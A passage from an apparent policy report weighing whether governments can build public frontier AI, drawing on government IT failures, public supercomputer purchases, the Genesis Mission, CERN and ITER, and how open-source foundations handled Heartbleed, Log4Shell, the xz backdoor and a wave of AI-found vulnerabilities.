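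Canada is now replacing Phoenix with a system called Dayforce. The main finding of a 2026 audit is that the government is so far managing the project in a way that should lead to accurate, timely pay and value for money, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce*. The government has set aside C$565.9 million over two years to configure and test the software before using it, Global News reports. That is more than three times the original budget for building Phoenix.

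*Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (2026), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, reports that Phoenix still had a backlog of more than 233,000 pay transactions in September 2025, and that errors in them could carry over into its replacement, Dayforce. In January 2026, after the audit period, the department cut about three years from the schedule for moving everyone to Dayforce, which leaves much less time to clear the backlog. Compressing the schedule was also one of the mistakes made with Phoenix. The government expects the replacement to cost more than C$4.2 billion, but the auditor general, Karen Hogan, calls this figure rough and expects the actual cost to be higher.

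### The Virtual Case File

The FBI wanted the Virtual Case File to replace an outdated case management system that left agents dependent on paper. It was part of the Trilogy modernization program, which also included new desktop computers and a new network. The Justice Department's inspector general audited Trilogy in February 2005 and found that its budget had grown from $380 million to $581 million. About $170 million of this was for the Virtual Case File. The FBI had rejected the version its contractor, SAIC, delivered in December 2003, and abandoned the software in 2005 after a limited trial.

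The inspector general blamed requirements that the FBI never settled, a contract without firm milestones or penalties, and constant turnover. Fifteen people held key technology management positions on Trilogy in about three years. The computers and the network did arrive, though late. The FBI's next attempt, Sentinel, also had trouble with a contractor. In 2010 the FBI took over most of the development, and agents began using the system in 2012.

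### Projects that worked

The health department had already built a simpler version of HealthCare.gov. Plan Finder, which opened in July 2010, let people look up insurance plans but not buy them. A small team of technical experts from the department and the White House built it in three months for about $17 million. The department reported that it ran smoothly and had about 2 million visitors in its first year. The HHS Office of Inspector General repeats this without disputing it. Staff later told the inspectors that this early success may have led them to underestimate the full site.

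The second example comes from England's National Programme. The department spent about £2 billion on national systems, including a broadband network for the health service and a system for sharing X-rays electronically. These were almost complete by 2011, and the National Audit Office judged that most were providing valuable infrastructure and services.

Both successes came from the same departments as the failures, at about the same time, so the type of project seems to matter at least as much as the type of organization. An X-ray viewer does much the same job in every hospital, while a full patient record system has to fit how each hospital works. The FBI likewise got its computers and network but not its case software. This is mildly encouraging for public AI, since a computing cluster has more in common with a network than with a patient record system. But the projects that succeeded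 were also easier, and nobody had to keep them ahead of competitors.

### Which causes apply to AI

The auditors weren't thinking about language models, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from how developers train and serve them.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Pre-training a model | Serving it to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting requirements | HealthCare.gov, National Programme, Virtual Case File | Rarely, once the run starts | Yes |
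| Old systems to connect | HealthCare.gov, National Programme, Phoenix | No | Only if the service uses personal records |
| Many users at launch | HealthCare.gov, Phoenix | No | Yes, unless access expands gradually |
| Divided authority | HealthCare.gov, National Programme | Yes, especially in a consortium | Yes |
| Weak technical staff or high turnover | HealthCare.gov, Virtual Case File | Yes | Yes |
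| Procurement rules and poor contracts | HealthCare.gov, National Programme, Virtual Case File | Yes, when buying chips and data centers | Yes |
| Local offices that must change how they work | National Programme, Phoenix | No | No |

Divided authority is probably the most worrying cause for current proposals. Seven governments, the European Commission and private funders back EFAI, the new European laboratory. If they all have a say in what it builds, it could end up like CMS, where no one person could settle a dispute. On Phoenix, by contrast, three executives had plenty of control, but nobody independent checked what they told their boss. A public laboratory therefore needs one person in charge and someone outside the project who can find out whether it is working.

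Procurement rules are a less straightforward cause of these failures than critics usually suggest. The inspectors mostly faulted CMS for skipping steps on HealthCare.gov, such as writing an acquisition strategy and thoroughly checking contractors' past work. Critics could reply that officials take shortcuts because the full process is too slow. That may be true, but then exempting an AI laboratory from the rules could produce quick, bad contracts.

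All four projects relied on private contractors, which gives some support to Sitaraman and Pascal's view that government should hire more technologists. Government experts built Plan Finder, and Sentinel recovered after the FBI took over the work. But the inspectors put most of the blame for HealthCare.gov on CMS's management, and many of the same contractors did good work once someone was directing them. In-house engineers would have helped CMS choose a database and notice trouble earlier, but they couldn't have made up for the missing leader without the authority to make decisions.

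### What HealthCare.gov implies for a public model

In the Washington Examiner, Nighohossian infers from the failed launch of HealthCare.gov that government can't build or improve something as sophisticated as AI. This inference is weak for pre-training. A training run has one user, the laboratory itself, and nobody loses health coverage or a paycheck if it finishes a month late. Engineers can also measure its progress by the model's error in predicting text. This error should fall fairly regularly, so they can usually see within hours or days that something is wrong. CMS, by contrast, found out five days before launch that HealthCare.gov had far too little capacity. A laboratory can also train small versions of a model before it commits to the full one, much like the pilot that Phoenix never had.

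The inference is stronger for the rest of the work. Developers can't tell from a falling prediction error whether a model is useful or which requests it should refuse. If ministers and legislators argue about those questions during post-training, the requirements could shift as much as they did for HealthCare.gov. Policy disputes and lawsuits took up much of the time for building that site, and a politically controversial AI model could lose time in the same way.

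Serving a model to a whole country would again create huge demand on the first day. A public laboratory could reduce that demand by admitting users gradually, which CMS couldn't easily do with a coverage deadline three months away. If the laboratory published the model's weights, other organizations could run copies too.

Phoenix is the best evidence for Nighohossian's prediction of early obsolescence. The maker of its underlying commercial software was due to stop supporting it in 2018, two years after Phoenix launched, and the department had no plan to upgrade it. AI changes faster than payroll software, so a public laboratory that treated its model as a one-time purchase, or locked itself into ten-year contracts as England's health department did, would fall behind even if its first training run went perfectly.

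## The record of public supercomputing and large science collaborations

Public laboratories have bought some of the world's fastest computers for decades and replaced them every few years, whereas the officials behind Phoenix never planned to replace their software regularly. Since 1996 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains nuclear weapons, has acquired 13 major machines to simulate those weapons, nearly all with a working life of four to eight years. Such machines are the closest public equivalent of an AI training cluster.

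If public bodies can obtain and run the hardware for a frontier model, the record of public supercomputing and large science collaborations should contain evidence of it. Both the supercomputers and the big physics collaborations look weakest on speed.

### How a laboratory buys a supercomputer

A laboratory buying a supercomputer usually wants chips and networks that don't exist yet, so the Department of Energy pays for design work years ahead. Its PathForward program gave contracts to six companies. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024) traces the network and the AMD chip design in the department's Frontier machine to PathForward and earlier design contracts.

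The later steps are easiest to follow for El Capitan, a supercomputer for weapons work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, because GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (April 2021) audited the project. In 2019 the contractor that runs Livermore signed two contracts with the manufacturer Cray, one for up to $105 million of research and one for up to $523 million to build the machine. The contracts divided the work into 105 milestones, and by August 2020 NNSA had paid $11.3 million for the first ten. Cray also had to build three pilot systems, each closer to the final design, so that programmers could start adapting their software. NNSA planned to review the pilots in early 2022 and either approve the full machine or end the contract. After delivery, the laboratory runs acceptance tests to check that the machine performs as promised before researchers can use it.

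Unlike the late changes to HealthCare.gov, this one was planned, because NNSA deliberately left some of the design open after signing the contract so that it could use newer technology. Negotiating the choice of technology moved the decision on the full machine from December 2020 to February 2022, but officials told GAO that they got significantly higher performance for the same price.

Researchers apply for time on machines for open science, and panels of other scientists judge the applications. Diachin reports that six teams won a total of 7 million node-hours on Frontier this way. A node is a small group of chips, and Frontier has about 9,400 nodes, so the six teams shared the equivalent of roughly one month of the whole machine. Sharing a machine is a sensible way to serve many sciences, but a frontier AI laboratory would want the whole machine for months.

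NNSA's planning for El Capitan fell short of government auditors' standards. Officials were supposed to compare different ways of meeting their needs before choosing one, but GAO found that they had already decided to buy a supercomputer. They also let the contractor managing the purchase carry out the comparison, and the selection criteria appeared to favor the contractor's preferred option. GAO was more positive about how NNSA monitored the work once it had begun. El Capitan was supposed to be fully in use by March 2024. Livermore completed it later that year, and it became the world's fastest computer, according to IEEE's *Exascale Computing*.

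The auditors of HealthCare.gov also complained about skipped planning steps, and that project failed. Experience probably explains the difference. Livermore had bought machines like this for more than twenty years and could specify what it wanted in numbers, such as ten times the speed of its current computer. CMS had never built anything like HealthCare.gov. A public AI laboratory would be in Livermore's position when buying a cluster, but closer to CMS's when deciding what its model should do.

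### The Exascale Computing Project

An exascale computer can perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second. In 2016, before any existed, the Department of Energy started the Exascale Computing Project to prepare scientific software for them. The project's *Foundations to National Progress* describes a seven-year, $1.8 billion effort, and Diachin (2023), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, counts 1,000 participants at 15 laboratories and dozens of universities and companies.

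Lori Diachin, who directed the project, told the department's advisers in May 2024 that it had delivered "on time, under budget and far exceeding expectations." Outside experts checked the results, which were good. One target was for 6 of 11 important applications to perform at least 50 times better than at the start, and 9 did. Vendors completed all 267 of their design milestones. However, the minimum targets were fairly easy to meet. For example, the software had to earn only half of the available points for being used where intended, and it earned about 80%.

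A second GAO audit, *High-Performance Computing* (September 2021), reports that the department committed a total of $2.2 billion to exascale computing between 2016 and 2020, including money for machines. Most of the officials and outside experts GAO interviewed thought the department had made substantial progress. The audit mainly criticized the White House, which was supposed to report every year on the national computing strategy but published accomplishments only once, in 2018. Academics and companies said this made it hard to tell what work was left.

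### Frontier and Aurora

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the clearest success. In May 2022 it became the first confirmed exascale machine and went to the top of the Top500, the usual ranking of supercomputers. The Department of Energy had expected delivery in late 2021, and all of the project's teams had access to the full system by April 2023. Frontier does not need its own power plant, although engineers had once projected that exascale computers would.

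Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, went much worse. In 2015 the department ordered it from Intel for 2018. Intel then dropped the planned processor, and the department changed the order to an exascale machine for 2021. Intel was late with the new chips too. Workers finished installing Aurora in June 2023, and in May 2024 it ranked second in the world with only 87% of the machine in use. Diachin lists problems with its storage, network and other hardware. Argonne opened it to researchers generally in January 2025, seven years after the original date, though it was far more powerful than the machine first ordered.

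Diachin's description of the project as "on time" applies only to its software, because the laboratories bought the machines separately. People who quote it as a verdict on the whole exascale effort leave out the machine purchases, which were the worst part.

Intel, a private company, caused most of Aurora's delay, so the delay is weak evidence against government. But a public AI laboratory would depend on the same kind of supplier. The department limited the damage by using AMD chips in Frontier and El Capitan, so Intel's problems delayed only one of three machines. The software teams had also written their programs to run on chips from different makers, which took a lot of extra work. An AI laboratory could avoid most of the risk by buying chips that are already on sale, though it would never have the newest design first.

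### JUPITER and the European auditors

Europe did roughly that with JUPITER, the German machine mentioned earlier. EuroHPC, through which the EU and European countries buy computers together, signed the main contract in October 2023 for a machine with Nvidia chips of a type then entering production. The Jülich research center opened JUPITER in September 2025, and it reached exascale two months later. The budget was about €500 million, including several years of operation.

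Several governments shared the cost of the Jülich computer and still got one of the world's fastest machines in about two years, which is encouraging for multinational AI projects. Jülich had run large computers for decades, and everyone knew it would be the host.

The EU's wider AI spending has a poorer record. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU uses its money, concluded in May 2024 that the European Commission and national governments had coordinated their AI plans badly and hadn't systematically tracked what they invested. The Commission spent more on AI research but failed to attract much additional private money. The gap between American and European AI investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The audit covered grants, testing facilities and support for companies, so it doesn't contradict the success of JUPITER. EuroHPC had to buy only one machine, while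 the Commission's AI plans included dozens of programs with no one in charge of coordinating them.

### Company clusters

| Machine | Main user | AI chips | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Scientists | About 38,000 | 3 years from contract to first ranking |
| Aurora | Scientists | About 64,000 | Nearly 10 years from first order to general use |
| JUPITER | Scientists and some AI developers | About 24,000 | 2 years from contract to opening |
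| Colossus | xAI | 100,000, then 200,000 | 122 days, then 92 more |
| Project Rainier | Anthropic | Nearly 500,000 by October 2025 | Less than a year from announcement |

The company figures come from xAI and from Amazon, which built Rainier. The times don't all start at the same point. xAI's 122 days cover fitting out an existing factory in Memphis with chips that Nvidia was already selling, while Frontier's three years include finishing the design of new chips. The chips also differ in power, and Amazon's are weaker than Nvidia's best. JUPITER and Colossus are the fairest comparison because they use the same generation of Nvidia chips. By early 2025, xAI had about eight times as many chips as JUPITER would have when it opened that September.

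The Top500 is a poor guide to AI training capacity. It ranks machines by how fast they solve equations with 64-bit numbers, the precision that climate and weapons simulations need. AI training can use much less precise numbers, which most chips process far faster. Frontier's speed rises from 1.2 exaflops (10¹⁸ calculations per second) on the standard test to 10.2 on one that mixes precise and less precise numbers, where it falls behind Aurora, a slower machine on the standard test. Companies also rarely enter their AI clusters in the ranking, so a government can own the top-ranked machine and still have far less training capacity than xAI.

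The gap in electricity is similar. NNSA expected El Capitan to draw about 29 megawatts. OpenAI and its partners planned 1,200 megawatts for their Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 40 times as much.

Companies also reserve these clusters for their own models, while nuclear physicists, climate scientists and many others share Frontier. In its first months, 361 people from the Exascale Computing Project alone ran programs on it. Sharing the machine is a choice. A government could give one team a whole machine for a year, but it would have to explain to the other users why they had lost their time on it. The Swiss universities behind Apertus had to train it on Alps, a shared machine.

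Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left a national laboratory's computing center for Microsoft, thinks the deeper problem is incentives. In informal notes, he suggests that few people care if Frontier is late and a big simulation has to wait another six to twelve months. AI companies make fortunes on leads of a few months, so their customers push them much harder than scientists push a laboratory. He also argues that governments often choose data center sites for political reasons, when they should choose them for power, space and cooling. He concludes that government "will never catch up."

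The Aurora supercomputer supports his argument. Scientists waited years for it, but Argonne National Laboratory stayed open and the Department of Energy kept the contract. At the growth rate Abecassis and colleagues give, the leading training run would cost 55% more after a delay of only six months and 140% more after twelve.

But "never" is too strong. Laboratories tolerate delays because their users can usually wait, and that might change if a government decided it urgently needed a frontier model. Officials hurried to repair HealthCare.gov, though only for a few months. Lockwood's notes also describe government budgets as too volatile for people to build careers on, and that volatility is probably harder to fix than the lack of urgency.

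### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy now has a large AI program but hasn't used it to compete with the frontier companies. The White House launched the program, called the Genesis Mission, in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It connects the department's 17 national laboratories, their computers and their data with universities and companies.

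The first $320 million of Genesis Mission funding went largely to projects at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The Department of Energy offered another $293 million in March 2026. In July, the president's science adviser put federal commitments at more than $5 billion (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). By October the mission had chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

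Accounts differ on how much of this money is new. Lockwood says his understanding is that the department took the $293 million from its existing research offices, relabeled it, and made the same offices compete to get it back. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, rejects reports that it diverts research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Lockwood has a stronger case on the first package, since $95 million of the $320 million went to a scientific software program and a fusion experiment that are both much older than Genesis. Which of them is right would matter a lot for a frontier laboratory, because relabeled research grants can't pay for a new cluster.

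Companies have also pledged a great deal, mostly in their own products. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 partners promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. A credit is worth its face value only to someone who would have bought the product anyway, and it gives researchers a reason to build their work around that supplier. The department also required larger teams applying for the $293 million to include a private partner.

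Some new public machines will be bigger. Lockwood lists Lux and Equinox, with around 10,000 AI chips each. A third, Solstice, is supposed to have 100,000, with the cloud company Oracle as a partner. That would match the number in the first stage of Colossus, which xAI finished in 2024.

### Who builds the models for Genesis

The Department of Energy mostly builds its general-purpose AI on models developed by other organizations. Its *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes AI agents built on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry," along with frontier models that department staff adapt to their own needs. The department's laboratories do train specialized models for fields such as chemistry and materials, using data from their simulations and experiments. In May 2026 the startup Reflection AI agreed to supply models that the department can customize, according to Axios' *Reflection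 AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model.

The department's most ambitious language model is Genesis-Science-1, announced in July 2026 with Arcee AI, a San Francisco startup. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) promises a "trillion-parameter-class" model for scientific work, with open weights and a technical report. The model is meant to write and repair scientific code, run simulations and recover when they fail, while people approve decisions about safety, publication and computing time.

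Arcee AI does most of the work of building Genesis-Science-1. According to the company's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), it obtains the computing power, curates the training data, and handles pre-training and post-training. The national laboratories supply scientific data, choose realistic tasks and check the model's work. In August the Department of Energy (2026) also invited universities and other companies to contribute data and models, with new deadlines expected every three months.

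A trillion parameters sounds like a frontier model, but it is a weak guide to training cost. Arcee's largest existing model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters and uses only 13 billion for each token, or about 3%. Suppose Genesis-Science-1 has a trillion, uses the same share and trains on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier:

Training compute ≈ 6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

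JUPITER could do that in about five days at the speed assumed earlier. The real model may well use more parameters per token or more text, but the department's own machines could probably handle the pre-training run. Surprisingly, Arcee has to find the compute. The department may not want to interrupt its scientific users, or Arcee may work faster on rented Nvidia chips than on Frontier's AMD ones.

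*Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee spent about $20 million on all its 2025 models, including salaries. The first Genesis package was 16 times that, so money can't be what stops the department from training a large model. The department may lack people who have done it before, or it may see no reason to repeat what companies already do. The arrangement with Arcee fits both explanations, so it doesn't prove that the laboratories couldn't train such a model themselves.

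Arcee isn't at the frontier either. Its chief executive says the goal is to catch up with Chinese open-weight models, and thinks America is "far ahead" in closed ones. If Genesis-Science-1 succeeds, it will be good evidence that national laboratories can help a company make a useful scientific model, but weak evidence for public frontier AI, because the company controls the training and the target is below the frontier.

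Arcee promised to release Genesis-Science-1 before the end of 2026. In September, the Department of Energy's project site (2026) still described it as a future model, and contributors had until September 14 to submit material for post-training. Arcee had apparently not released the model by early December.

### The CERN analogy

Twelve countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, when Europe was losing scientists to America and no single European country could afford to compete. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" see the same situation today.

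Hoos and Irgens, who help lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success to six features. A treaty gives CERN legal standing and stable funding for decades. It takes only public money, and it is independent of industry and of any one government. Each member country sends a political and a scientific delegate to its council. The work happens mainly at one site, and researchers come for a while and take what they learn home. Hoos and Irgens accuse the European Commission of borrowing CERN's name for AI programs that lack these features, including a set of supercomputers around Europe and a group of research grants.

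EFAI, the new European laboratory, is closer to their idea but still relies on private donors, whose commitments run for five years. By comparison, CERN's Large Hadron Collider took 14 years to go from approval to first use.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometer ring that smashes protons together. CERN's council approved it in 1994, and CERN planned to finish it in 2005. A review in 2001 found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than its original 2.6 billion, an overrun of 18%. CERN moved the opening to 2007 but didn't start the collider until September 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault wrecked part of it, and repairs took another year. In 2012 physicists at the collider announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle the collider's supporters had most wanted to find.

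By the standards of large IT projects, 18% is a modest overrun. The delay hardly mattered to the result because no other collider could reach the same energies. The Tevatron, an American rival, kept looking for the Higgs boson in the meantime but hadn't found it by the time CERN was ready.

International science projects can also go much worse. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, backed by China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to switch it on in about ten years at a cost of roughly €5 billion. ITER's 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and the main fusion experiments in 2039, and the cost has passed €20 billion. Members make many of the parts at home, so that their industries benefit, and ship them to France for assembly. A part that arrives late or the wrong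 shape holds up the whole project. CERN also accepted some parts from abroad for its collider, but it designed the machine and ran the project from one place.

The two cases suggest that a multinational AI laboratory should put its people in one place and let them buy whatever they need, even if some members get fewer contracts. Politicians may find this hard to accept. Spreading data centers and model components among the members would help get an agreement signed, but it would be a bad way to train a model.

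Even a laboratory as well run as CERN would struggle with the pace of AI. The collider was three and a half years late, and in that time the cost of the leading AI training run would grow more than twentyfold at the rate Abecassis and colleagues give. Physicists can also use and improve a collider for decades, whereas new generations of AI chips and models arrive roughly every year. Users have little reason to wait for a public model if a better one is already available. The CERN analogy works better for slower research that companies neglect, where being second matters less.

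Some supporters agree that CERN is only a partial model. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of countries pooling money but says the research structure "cannot be a copy-paste." It would instead borrow from ARPA, the American defense research agency, by letting program directors start projects with universities and companies, alongside permanent in-house teams. The institution would be a joint undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC, and JUPITER shows that such a body can buy a big computer quickly. This design answers the objection about speed better than CERN's own structure does, but it needs €30–35 billion over three years, about thirty times EFAI's initial funding.

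## How open-source foundations maintain and secure critical software

Every computer on the Top500 list, including Frontier and JUPITER, runs Linux, an operating system that no government or company controls. The clusters on which companies train AI models generally run it too, and many of those companies write their training code in PyTorch, which belongs to a nonprofit. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard in 2020, though Google trains Gemini with its own software. Supporters of public AI have good reason to cite Linux and PyTorch, because companies at the frontier depend on them, but companies also pay most of the people who work on these projects.

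### What a foundation does

A software foundation gives a project a neutral legal home. It manages the project's money, trademarks and rules, and usually hosts its websites and code. Most foundations leave the programming to others. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, oversees hundreds of projects and has a policy of not paying people to write code.

Linux is slightly unusual in that Linus Torvalds, who started it in 1991, personally owns the trademark and still decides what goes into the kernel. The kernel is the core of the system and shares out memory and processor time among programs. The Linux Foundation pays Torvalds and a few other kernel developers. In 2024 the foundation spent only about 2% of its budget on the kernel and most of the rest on other projects, conferences and training.

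PyTorch began at Meta, which moved it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation in September 2022. BigDATAwire's *Meta Transitions PyTorch to the Linux Foundation* (2022) put the number of contributors at over 2,400. The planned board consisted of AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). The Decoder reported that Meta wanted to keep business and technical decisions separate, so the board would handle money while the programmers who maintain PyTorch decided what went into it. In 2025 the PyTorch Foundation started hosting other AI projects, including vLLM, a program for serving models that began at the University of California, Berkeley.

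PyTorch is therefore a nonprofit project whose budget large companies control. Sharing that control stops any one company from taking over the project, but it gives the public no say. A government that wanted democratic control of an AI model could copy the legal form but would need a very different board.

### Who writes the code

A developer who wants to change Linux emails a small edit, called a patch, to the maintainers of that part of the kernel. A maintainer who approves the patch signs it and passes it up toward Torvalds, who releases a new version every nine or ten weeks. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counts 14,344 changes in the version released that February, made by 2,141 developers who worked for at least 227 employers.

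| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of sign-offs on other people's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Linux Foundation | 1.1% or less | 3.4% |
| No employer | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Unknown | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Meta's influence extends beyond the patches it writes, because it also employs maintainers who decide whether to accept other contributors' patches. The Linux Foundation accounts for a small share of both the patches and these decisions.

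*Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) attributes 4.2% of changes to people with no employer and 11.7% to people whose employer is unknown. That leaves about 84% from consultants and people with known employers. A few of those employers are nonprofits, and some developers with unknown employers surely work for companies. Because the figure counts changes, it doesn't show what share of the 2,362 contributors were paid. Many people send one patch and don't return. Of the 5,424 developers who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022, Corbet found that 36% never appeared in another release.

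The economists Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle studied what happened after Meta handed control of PyTorch to a nonprofit. They found that Meta contributed less and chip makers contributed more, while contributions from companies that only use PyTorch changed little. Nonprofit governance attracted new labor, but from companies that sell products used with the software.

Whether this would work for a public AI model depends on why companies contribute. Intel pays people to work on Linux because few customers would buy a server chip that couldn't run it. Rivals can share the cost of an operating system and compete on everything else. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell frontier models, so they would have little reason to give a public competitor their best engineers. Chip makers and companies that spend heavily on AI have more reason to help, and Nvidia and AMD have pledged products to the Genesis Mission.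 A public laboratory would still have to pay for most of the kinds of work that companies contribute to Linux.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Paid contributors tend to work on what their employers need, and for years few employers thought about the small libraries that almost everyone used. Three security failures exposed this neglect.

OpenSSL encrypts the connections to many websites. At the end of 2011, its developers accepted code from a German doctoral student that let one computer check whether another was still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The new code didn't check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The reviewer missed the mistake.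 An engineer at Google and Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently in 2014, and the bug became known as Heartbleed. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that half a million secure websites were vulnerable.

OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time. It received about $2,000 a year in donations, and most of its foundation's other income came from consulting. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation had gathered pledges of $3.9 million over three years from about a dozen technology companies. Some of this money paid two OpenSSL developers to work full time.

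Log4j, an Apache project, is a library that Java programs use to keep a log of events. In 2013 its developers added a feature that let log entries fetch information from other servers. In 2021 Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud division realized that if attackers got a program to log a certain line of text, for instance by typing it into a chat window, Log4j could download code from their server and run it. Apache's volunteers released a fix the day after a working attack became public. The fix was incomplete, and they issued three more versions that month. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

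After the Log4Shell flaw came to light, the White House called technology companies and foundations to a meeting. Google and Microsoft put $5 million into Alpha-Omega, a new Linux Foundation project for securing open-source software, and in May 2022 companies pledged another $30 million for a wider plan. The German government's Sovereign Tech Fund later paid developers to maintain Log4j, a rare case of public money directly funding open-source maintenance.

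The backdoor in xz Utils, a compression program, was deliberate. Lasse Collin maintained the software alone and unpaid. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches, while other accounts, probably belonging to the same attacker, complained that Collin was too slow and should let somebody else help. Collin eventually let Jia Tan publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with hidden code that would let the attacker take over many Linux servers remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the hidden code after noticing that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. The code had reached only test and frequently updated editions of Linux, and their developers removed it within about a day of the public warning. No rescue as large as the earlier ones followed. In November 2024 GitHub, which hosts code for most open-source projects,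 launched a $1.25 million fund for 125 projects, and the German agency began a fellowship for maintainers.

| | Time in released software before discovery | From private report to first fix |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 2 years | 6 days |
| Log4Shell | 8 years | 16 days |
| xz Utils | 5 weeks | About 1 day |

Company employees found all three flaws, and in each case the developers responded quickly once they knew. But too few people had looked at the code earlier. Most of the funding arrived after a disaster, and ten years after Heartbleed one exhausted volunteer was still responsible for software on millions of servers.

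Companies have had serious security failures too, so this record doesn't show that they do better. In 2020 attackers put a backdoor into network software from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The backdoor wasn't publicly discovered for about nine months. Open source code helped Freund investigate the xz backdoor quickly, although luck also played a large part.

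### The flood of flaws found by AI

AI has made finding software flaws much easier than fixing them. Daniel Stenberg and six other volunteers maintain cURL, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. They received 181 security reports in 2025, about as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). So many were AI-generated junk that in January 2026 Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the problem has since shifted from bad reports to the number of good ones.

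Anthropic's search for flaws with its model Claude Mythos Preview shows the size of the backlog. By 22 May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Security firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or 91%. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97, though some reports were probably too recent for anyone to have fixed them. If 91% of the unreviewed flaws were also real, there would be about 19,000 more, but the firms may have started with the most convincing ones. Anthropic (2026) now takes maintainers' workload into account when it sends reports. It also lowered its published totals in November after finding that many of the reported flaws were duplicates.

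Linux has far more paid staff than cURL, but it has also struggled. Version 7.3, released in October 2026, set records with 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 41% more than in February. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," said the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Kicinski had signed off on 991 of other people's changes in the 70 days before version 6.19, about 14 a day. The networking maintainers now use several frontier models to help review patches. One reviewer of the memory code stepped down over the time wasted on bad AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware (*Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*).

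The Linux kernel's developers have also changed their rules for reporting security flaws. Normally, someone who finds a flaw keeps it secret while the developers prepare a fix. But several researchers now tend to find the same flaw with AI within a day, so secrecy mostly delays the repair. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that reporters must now treat any bug found with AI as public. They post the fix openly but send the code that triggers the bug only to the maintainers. The maintainers will probably drop a report if the person who sent it doesn't answer their questions within seven days.

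In November, Linus Torvalds saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted Linux patches had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). AI is also writing more of the fixes. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that in one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. Linux was still released on schedule in October, even with record numbers of patches, so nonprofit coordination seems to have held up under a sudden increase in work.

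Foundations have mainly helped with guidance and money. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort and fix the reports, according to the Atlantic Council. The donors were AI and technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Through the project, Anthropic added $4 million for open-source foundations and up to $100 million in model credits, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*.

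However, the foundations cannot decide who gets the best tools. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from the Linux Foundation's cloud software arm, CNCF, tells maintainers that they can ask companies for access to restricted models but that some projects won't get it. This is a practical argument for public frontier AI, because a public laboratory with a model as good as Mythos could give every important project access without a company's permission.

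### Proofs for 123 libraries

Finding bugs one by one never shows that none remain. Developers often test software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. But an input of just 10 bytes has 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible values, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take more than 30 billion years.

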